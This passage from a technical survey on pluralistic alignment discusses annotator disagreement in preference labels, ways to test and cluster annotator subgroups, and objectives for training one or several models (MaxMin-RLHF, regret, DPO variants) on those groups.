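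In their research on diverging preferences, Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied identifiability) identified three of these causes: unclear prompts, response style and refusals. A prompt such as "Tell me about Mercury" could refer to the planet or the metal, and annotators may guess differently. The table lists the evidence that would favour each explanation.

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
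|---|---|
| Stable subgroups | People take the same side when asked again, and their choices predict their choices on other prompts |
| Unclear prompts | Disagreement falls when the prompt includes the missing detail |
| Response style | Disagreement falls when both responses have the same length and format |
| Refusals | Disagreement is concentrated in pairs where one response refuses, and falls when both answer or both refuse |
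| Different readings of the instructions | People are consistent, but disagreement falls when the instructions define "helpful" |
| Answers formed on the spot | The same person's answer changes with time, wording or order |

Some of these explanations overlap with subgroups. If the same people always favour long answers or always object to refusals, they form a subgroup, and the comparison only shows what they and other people disagree about. But differences that depend on one ambiguous prompt won't predict anyone's choices on other prompts.

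Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels don't reflect a stable preference. An annotator may have no opinion but have to answer anyway, or may form an opinion from whatever the wording brings to mind and form a different one next time. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Among 683 pairs of very similar PRISM items, each pair rated by the same participant, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs.

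The researchers then classified 44 exact repeats with differences that large. They judged that 57% reflected no preference, 32% a preference formed on the spot, 9% a problem with the task, and 2% a genuine but unsettled preference. These percentages describe only the inconsistent cases, so they mostly exclude people with firm preferences, who would usually give similar ratings twice.

Clustering could make inconsistent annotators look like a subgroup with different views. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are on a 100-point scale, the less consistent half of annotators gave ratings 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards permissive judgements. But random answers also pull averages towards the middle of the scale. If a careful annotator gives a set of prompts an average of 80, someone with the same views who answers half of them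 at random would average about 65 and look more permissive.

Forced choices can also make people appear to disagree about responses they find equally acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each response separately. Three participants judged the responses to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two of them accepted more than one of the three responses, which asking for a single winner would have hidden.

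For 79% of prompts, more than one response had majority support, which shows that people often accept several responses. The researchers suggest that the extra responses reflect different cultural perspectives, but the result isn't evidence of shared perspectives. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting responses at random at that rate would have given about 80%.

### Choosing the number of groups

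The most direct way to choose the number of groups is to fit models with different numbers of groups and compare their predictions on held-out labels. Training accuracy doesn't work for this. When Eldagla and colleagues reran LoRe, an earlier personalization method, it predicted 99.5% of the training choices but only 61% of the held-out ones, fewer than the reward model it started from did. They held out whole conversation turns, so comparisons from one turn could not appear in both training and test data.

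Detecting a small gain in accuracy requires a large test set. If two models disagree on 10% of comparisons and one is a single percentage point more accurate, an analyst needs about 7,800 held-out labels for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Labels from the same person are correlated, which raises the number further.

When several reward models fit votes better than one, this is evidence of subgroups only if the single model could also predict split votes. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports that two to four reward models often match the vote shares on new prompts better than any single one. Each of its reward models always picks a definite winner, so a single model has to predict 100% or 0% for a 60/40 vote, while two models with weights of 60% and 40% can match it exactly. One Bradley–Terry model can match it too,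 so the improvement is not evidence of subgroups.

Another option is a prior that allows some groups to go unused. In Chawla and colleagues' version, ordering 1 takes a random share of the total weight, ordering 2 takes a random share of what is left, and so on. A concentration parameter γ controls how quickly the weight runs out. The analyst still chooses γ, and this choice can affect how many orderings the model finds. For 10,000 comparisons and no cap on the number of orderings, the prior alone implies about two orderings in use if γ is 0.1, and almost six if γ is 0.5. An analyst should therefore repeat the fit with several values of γ and be suspicious if the count rises and falls with the number the prior implies.

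Repeated fits can reveal unstable groups. An analyst can split each annotator's labels into two halves, form groups from each half, and check how often two people who share a group in one fit also share a group in the other. With two equally large groups, random assignment would produce about 50% agreement, so agreement must be well above that to suggest the groups are stable. Group numbers are arbitrary, so comparing the groups' scores requires first matching each group in one fit to the most similar group in the other.

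Shuffling annotator identities tests whether the groups depend on who gave each label. On prompts that many people judged, the analyst randomly swaps names among the annotators of each comparison. This keeps the vote shares the same but breaks the links between one person's choices. The analyst then repeats the procedure, including the search for groups, on each shuffled version. If annotators had no stable differences, the real data would have a 1% chance of giving a larger held-out gain than all of 99 shuffled versions.

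PRISM does not allow this shuffle because each prompt has only one annotator. An analyst can assign people to groups at random instead, but real groups might beat random ones merely because their members ask about similar topics. To check for this, the analyst can also form groups from the prompts alone. Groups based on choices should predict better than these prompt-based groups.

### Groups or a continuum

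Even groups that pass these checks may be slices of a continuous population, because K-means always returns the requested number of clusters. Suppose annotators' liking for short answers follows a bell curve, with most people near the middle. K-means with two clusters splits the annotators at the middle, where they are most concentrated. Those two clusters account for 64% of the variation in this preference, while three account for 81% and four for 88%.

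These clusters would improve predictions because people on either side of the cut differ on average. With enough data, repeated fits would put the cut in nearly the same place, and shuffling identities would remove the improvement. The checks can therefore show that people differ in a stable way, but not that they come in distinct types.

Two groups preserved 60% of the information for DICES and 51% for OpinionQA, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest that most people in these datasets may follow one of very few patterns. But people who vary continuously along a bell curve, with no distinct groups, could produce similar figures. Chawla and colleagues' tests don't resolve this ambiguity. All their synthetic data came from separate orderings, so the tests can't show how many orderings the method would report for a continuous population.

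If people fall into distinct groups rather than along a continuum, prediction should improve sharply as groups are added to the model, up to the right number, and hardly at all after that. With a continuum, the gains shrink gradually. Distinct groups should also leave few people near the boundaries, though noise can hide this gap unless each person has given enough labels to be placed accurately.

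Shi (2026), in *Population-Level Generative Modeling for Ranking Data*, models a continuous population directly. As in Chen and colleagues' PAL, each ranker's scores are a weighted blend of K typical sets of scores, which Shi calls preference types. The blended scores go into the Plackett–Luce model. The weights determine the ranker's position among the types. With two types, the possible positions form a line with a pure type at each end, and with three they form a triangle with a pure type at each corner. The model also learns how people are distributed across these positions, because it is meant to generate realistic rankings by new, imaginary people.

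The method first estimates each ranker's scores by maximum likelihood, assuming they are blends of K types. It then averages similar rankers to reduce noise and picks the K averages that best enclose the others as corners, which represent the pure types. Each ranker's position relative to the corners determines their weights, and a generative model learns the distribution of those weights. The types are identifiable if each has at least one ranker who follows it purely or almost purely. If every ranker mixes types, the method may mistake the most extreme rankers for pure types.

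A mixture with one type per person is the special case of the continuous model in which everyone is at a corner. In principle, an analyst could fit the continuous model and see whether people gather at the corners or spread out between them. This requires several labels per person, because with too few, even a continuous model can make a continuous population look like separate groups. Suppose one type prefers A to C by 2 points, the other prefers C to A by 2 points, and a ranker exactly halfway between them chooses A once. If the types are known, the weights that make this choice most probable put the ranker entirely in the type that prefers A. With three independent choices between A and C, the fit still puts a halfway ranker at a corner 25% of the time, and with ten choices, only about 2% of the time.

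## Training models on the recovered groups

Once the groups are known, a developer can train a separate language model for each, one model with a few group-specific parts, or a single model for everyone. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares a single model to an election with one winner, and a set of models to an election with several. A single model is the only option if the developer can't tell which group a user belongs to. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) adds that a single model can be preferable when an accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

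### Separate models and shared parts

Park and colleagues form the groups and fit their reward models together. All annotators share one set of text features, and each of K clusters has its own weights $\eta^{(k)}$ on them. The method chooses the weights that maximize

$$\sum_u \;\max_{k}\; \sum_j \log P_{\eta^{(k)}}(\text{label } j \text{ of } u)$$

The inner maximum assigns each annotator to the cluster that makes their labels most probable. The developer then trains one language model per cluster, using that cluster's reward model. A variant, ClusterDPO, skips the reward models and uses the language models to assign annotators. It resembles EM-DPO, except that it assigns each annotator entirely to one cluster.

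Their guarantee is the bound for hard groups described earlier, which combines noise with an error from differences within a cluster. Using more clusters makes the members of each cluster more alike but leaves fewer labels per cluster.

Low-rank adaptation, a common way to save memory, freezes the main model and adds a product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 has about 66,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many as the full matrix. Liu et al., in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, use adapters to capture what people's reward models have in common while allowing individual differences.

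Groups formed from preferences can stand in for traits that nobody recorded. In the earlier example of a college-admissions chatbot, well-off students would rather not read about the Pell Grant. If they form a cluster, their model learns to leave the grant out. A low-income student who shares their taste for short, informal answers may be put in the same cluster and never be told about it. Accuracy on held-back labels wouldn't reveal this harm, so Dong, Hu and colleagues seem right to measure fairness and unintended effects as well as performance in *When Personalization Meets Reality*. A developer could also ask a sample of users for demographic details and compare them across clusters.

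### Three objectives for a single model

A developer who wants one model has to decide how to combine the groups' interests. Let $R_h(\pi)$ be the average score that group h gives to the responses of model $\pi$, and let $R_h^*$ be the highest average that any model could achieve for that group alone. Three possible objectives are

$$\max_\pi \sum_h w_h R_h(\pi), \qquad \max_\pi\,\min_h R_h(\pi), \qquad \min_\pi\,\max_h\,\big[R_h^*-R_h(\pi)\big]$$

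The first is the weighted average. The second, which MaxMin-RLHF uses, is the score of the worst-off group. The third is the largest regret among the groups. A group's regret is how much it loses by not having its own model. Chidambaram and colleagues use regret in the final step of EM-DPO to combine the groups' models into one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls this step MinMax-DPO. The example below leaves out the penalty that developers usually add for drifting from the starting model.

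| Response | Group 1 (60%) | Group 2 (40%) | Weighted average | Worst-off group's score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | **3.6** | 0 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | **2** | 3 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 3.4 | 1 | **1** |

Each objective picks a different response. The average picks A, because group 1 is larger and gains a lot from it. The worst-off objective picks B, group 2's favourite, although group 1 gets three points less than it would from A and group 2 gets only two more. The regret objective picks C, which leaves each group one point short of its favourite. Only the average depends on the groups' sizes. It would switch to C if group 1 had less than half the annotators, and to B if it had less than a third.

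Better clustering can provide the scores and the weights, but someone still has to decide whether a large gain for one group justifies a loss for another. Shirali and colleagues favour the average, but they call the choice a social and policy question and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

An example from Shirali and colleagues shows how this choice can change which summaries rank first. Three equally large groups score summaries. One group gives long summaries a 4, another gives short ones a 4, and all three give medium ones a 1. All other scores are 0. Short and long summaries tie for the highest average, but DPO on pooled labels ranks medium ones first, which they count as a failure. MaxMin-RLHF would choose medium summaries by design, because they are the only kind that no group scores at 0.

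The choice need not be all or nothing. Park and colleagues consider a family of rules that runs from the average to the worst-off score:

$$\text{combined score}=\frac1\alpha\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_u e^{\alpha s_u}\Big)$$

This approaches the plain average over annotators as α approaches 0, and the lowest score as α becomes very negative. In the table, the rule picks A when α is close to 0, C when α is −0.1, and B when α is −1. The data don't determine α either.

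### Comparing scores between groups

The worst-off objective also has a technical problem, because preference labels determine each group's scores only up to a constant. Adding 4 to all of group 2's scores would leave every predicted label unchanged but make the objective pick C, and adding 10 would make it pick A. The same labels can therefore support any of the three responses.

Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a response's combined score depends only on the groups' scores for that response, a weighted average is essentially the only rule whose ranking doesn't change with such arbitrary choices. They conclude that this rules out the worst-off objective. The result doesn't apply to regret, which also uses each group's score for its favourite response, so the constant cancels.

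*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) fixes the constant by assuming that scores are weighted sums of known features with no constant term. This choice is only a convention, because adding 1 to a feature of every response would again leave all predicted labels unchanged while raising scores more for groups that value the feature more.

A group can gain influence just by labelling more carefully, because regret and the average still compare the size of score gaps between groups, and the Bradley–Terry model measures those gaps relative to noise. If group 2's annotators had the same tastes but answered with half the noise, their fitted scores would double to 0, 4 and 2. C would then have the highest average, with 3.8 against 3.6 for A.

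*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different goal that avoids comparing scores. A model should give each response at least roughly in proportion to the share of people who rank it first. In the paper's motivating example, two responses are almost tied. Without a penalty for drift, standard RLHF always gives the slightly more popular one, so a tiny shift in opinion would reverse its behaviour completely.

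Exact proportionality in the table would mean giving A 60% of the time and B 40%. Group 1 would then average 4.8 and group 2 0.8. Both groups would be better off if the model always gave C. But C is nobody's first choice, and Kim and colleagues point out that their definition ignores lower-ranked preferences. They also show that pairwise win rates don't always determine the groups' shares, so their method works with the range of shares the data allow. Groups recovered from labels linked to annotators would narrow that range.

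### When the worst-off group is small

MaxMin-RLHF can protect a group only if its reward model for that group is accurate, and an accurate model is difficult to train when the group has few labels. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated an experiment from the original MaxMin-RLHF paper in which a majority prefers positive film reviews and a minority prefers concise ones. The minority's scores got worse as its share of the annotators fell, and the two groups came close to parity only once that share reached about 20%.

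Their remedy, SharedRep-RLHF, first learns shared features from everyone's labels, as Park and colleagues' model does, but it gives separate weights to groups instead of individuals. If a minority agrees with the majority about clarity, for example, the method can learn about clarity from both groups' labels. The final training step still maximizes the worst-off group's score.

The method was tested on film reviews and school mathematics problems. In mathematics, the minority mostly wanted explanations that included guiding questions. The table shows the minority's average score. A model trained on the true scores reached 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

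| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features between the reward models helped at every minority size tested on reviews, but on mathematics it helped only when the minority was 10% or smaller. With a minority of 15% or 20%, separate reward models did better, perhaps because the shared features suited the minority less well than features learned from its own labels. MaxMin-RLHF scored higher with a 1% minority than with a 5% minority, although it had fewer minority labels to learn from. This suggests that results vary between training runs by more than the reported margins of about 0.003.

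In Mukherjee and colleagues' bound, every group's error shrinks as the total number of labels grows. This is too optimistic, because a group's own weights can be learned only from that group's labels, as with an individual's weights in Park and colleagues' model. Mukherjee and colleagues also equate the worst-off group with the one whose ideal model spreads its probability most evenly over responses. These aren't always the same group, because adding a constant to one group's scores can change which group is worst off without changing any group's ideal model.

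In these experiments, the researchers constructed the groups and knew who belonged to each. A clustering method that has to infer the groups may absorb a small minority into a larger one. The worst-off objective then protects only the blended group, whose scores mostly reflect the majority. A developer who uses MaxMin-RLHF to protect minorities therefore needs to check for small clusters first.

### What DPO gains from knowing the annotators

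Ordinary DPO on mixed labels doesn't maximize the weighted average, because it ranks responses by Borda count, which depends on what each response is compared against. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two groups judge three responses, and raising the third response's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two DPO prefers. They also estimated scores for 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and found that changing how often each answer option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136.

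Anonymous labels can't fix this, but knowing which two labels came from the same person allows a partial correction. Suppose half the annotators prefer one response by 2 points and the other half are indifferent. The average gap is 1, but the response wins 69% of the time, which DPO reads as a gap of 0.80. The error arises because the win probability is a curved function of the gap. Shirali and colleagues add the next term of the approximation:

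$$P(\text{win})\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

Here σ is the Bradley–Terry curve, Δ is an annotator's gap and $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap. A model trained on linked labels estimates the variance by predicting how often one person would make the same choice twice. This estimates persistent disagreement, the $\tau$ introduced earlier, without asking anyone twice. With a perfect estimate, the corrected gap in the example would be 1.01.

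The correction works less well when groups strongly disagree. In the earlier table, group 1 prefers A to B by 3 and group 2 prefers B to A by 2. The weighted average gap is 1 in favour of A, and A wins 62% of the votes, but the only gap that reproduces this vote exactly under the corrected formula is 1.8 in favour of B. In simulations with three groups, a single correction still moved DPO towards the responses with the highest average, and exaggerating it moved DPO further.

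### Why no direct method uses all the labels

Shirali and colleagues then consider much richer data, in which a member of every group labels every pair. They show that DPO becomes consistent if it uses only the pairs on which all the groups agree and multiplies the score gap by the number of groups. Consistent here means that it approaches the best model for the average score as data accumulate.

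The reason is that agreement depends only on the sum of the gaps. If the groups' gaps between A and B are $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_H$, then

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose A})}{P(\text{all choose B})}=\prod_h\frac{\sigma(\Delta_h)}{\sigma(-\Delta_h)}=e^{\Delta_1+\dots+\Delta_H}$$

With gaps of 3 and −2, both groups choose A 11.4% of the time and B 4.2% of the time. The ratio is 2.72, or $e^1$, and its logarithm correctly gives the sum of the gaps, 1, and their average, 0.5, when both groups count equally. But the groups disagree the other 84% of the time, and the method discards those pairs. Ten groups with no preference on a pair would all agree only once in 512 times.

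Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, a consistent loss cannot use any pair with a disagreement if it depends on the responses only through their probabilities under the trained and starting models. Roughly, how often the groups disagree depends on their individual gaps, while a single model represents only the average gap. Two populations can have the same average gap but different rates of disagreement, and a loss that used those rates would tend to produce different models for them.

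To test the agreement method, researchers trained Llama-3-8B on chatbot data relabelled by three artificial groups, which preferred long, short and medium-length texts respectively. The table shows how often the trained model ranked test pairs in the same order as the true average score.

| Training | Reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous labels, all groups pooled | 89.6% | 67.4% |
| Only labels on which all three groups agree | 93.9% | 71.7% |

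Both methods gained 4.3 points from using the groups. However, the researchers resampled the groups' choices on each pair until all three agreed, so no pair was lost. Real annotators would have to supply those extra labels. Choosing a reward model over DPO made a difference of 22 points, about five times the gain from using the groups.

### Splitting the data before DPO

The impossibility result concerns training a single model directly on labels from several groups. Splitting the data first offers a way around it, because all labels within a correctly recovered group follow one set of scores. DPO on that group's labels is therefore consistent and uses all of them.

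In principle, the group models can be combined without any further training. Averaging the scores implied by the groups' DPO models and solving for the best single model gives

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\prod_h \pi_h(y\mid x)^{w_h}$$

Multiplying the group models' probabilities favours responses that are reasonably likely under every model, unlike picking one of the models at random for each prompt. Sampling whole responses exactly from this product is impractical because the probabilities have to add up to 1 over all possible texts.

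Shirali and colleagues recommend a more practical route, in which the developer trains a reward model for each group, averages their scores, relabels a set of pairs using the averages, and runs DPO once on the new labels. Drawing each label with its Bradley–Terry probability preserves the size of the gaps between scores, whereas always marking the higher-scoring response as the winner would preserve only their order. This procedure uses disagreements and is consistent if the groups' reward models are, but the developer has to train and store all of those models. Mistakes in the groups also carry over into the averages.

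### Placing a new user

A developer who keeps a separate model for each group has to decide which one a new user gets. The first step of EM can make this choice with the groups' models frozen, using the groups' shares and the new user's labels. Park and colleagues leave out the shares and choose the group whose model gives the user's labels the highest likelihood.

Leaving them out matters when one group is small. Suppose group 2 has 10% of users, and each new user judges five pairs like A and C in the first table. On each pair, a group 1 user makes that group's typical choice 73% of the time, and a group 2 user makes the opposite choice 73% of the time. The table shows the expected mistakes for 1,000 new users.

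| Rule | Group 1 users misplaced (of 900) | Group 2 users misplaced (of 100) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest likelihood | 112 | 12 | 124 |
| Likelihood times group share | 18 | 41 | 59 |

Using the shares halves the total number of mistakes but more than triples the number that affect the minority. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy would use the shares and give two fifths of the minority the majority's model. Without the shares, more than half the people using the minority's model would belong to the majority, so retraining it on its users' feedback would gradually turn it into a second majority model.

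Asking better questions helps both groups. Group 1 picks A over B 95% of the time and group 2 picks B 88% of the time, so one answer comparing A and B reveals more about a user's group than two answers comparing A and C. If a user is between 33% and 50% likely to belong to group 1, the compromise response, C, has the highest expected score, so the developer can use it until more answers arrive.

Separate models can be better than a single model even when some users are put in the wrong group. Compared with a single model that always gives C, separate models give group 1 members a higher average score if the chance of misplacing them is below a third, and group 2 members if it is below a half. But a group 2 user who gets the wrong model receives A, with a score of 0, every time.

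### Adapting without groups

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a model to adapt to new people without assigning them to groups. The model receives a person's earlier comparisons as part of its input and predicts their next choice without retraining. In the simplest version, it computes the text-based net-win vector described earlier and converts it into reward weights using a fixed matrix.

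The fixed matrix causes errors for unfamiliar kinds of people. If choices are coded as +1 or −1, a preference gap of 1 gives an average of 0.46 and a gap of 4 gives 0.96, so the vector only about doubles when the preference becomes four times as strong. No single matrix can correct this for everyone, and Sun, Xu and Wei prove that the error can remain even with unlimited comparisons.

They conclude that adapting to unseen people from binary labels is impossible, even with more expressive models, but their proof covers only this one-layer model. Enough varied comparisons determine a person's weights, so the labels contain the information needed to adapt.

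They solve this by recording response times, because people decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the standard model of decision-making they use, the average choice divided by the average time is exactly twice the score gap. The table shows how often GPT-2, a small language model, predicted people's choices correctly.

| Test | Familiar people, choices only | New kind of people, choices only | Familiar people, with times | New kind of people, with times |
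|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 92.5% | 69.4% | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| Food choices, 4 comparisons | 60.6% | 58.1% | 63.3% | 60.5% |
| Food choices, 16 comparisons | 67.5% | 63.1% | 71.0% | 70.5% |

The food data come from 42 people choosing between pairs of snacks. Response times would be harder to use with chatbot answers, because people spend much of that time reading, and a long answer takes longer to read however strong the preference. The theory also averages choices and times over several people with the same preferences, so it still relies partly on groups.

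For a user who clearly belongs to a known group, a few comparisons are enough to choose that group's model, which may have been trained on thousands of labels. In-context adaptation is more attractive for people who fall between groups or outside all of them, but in the simulation without response times, it does worst on new kinds of people.
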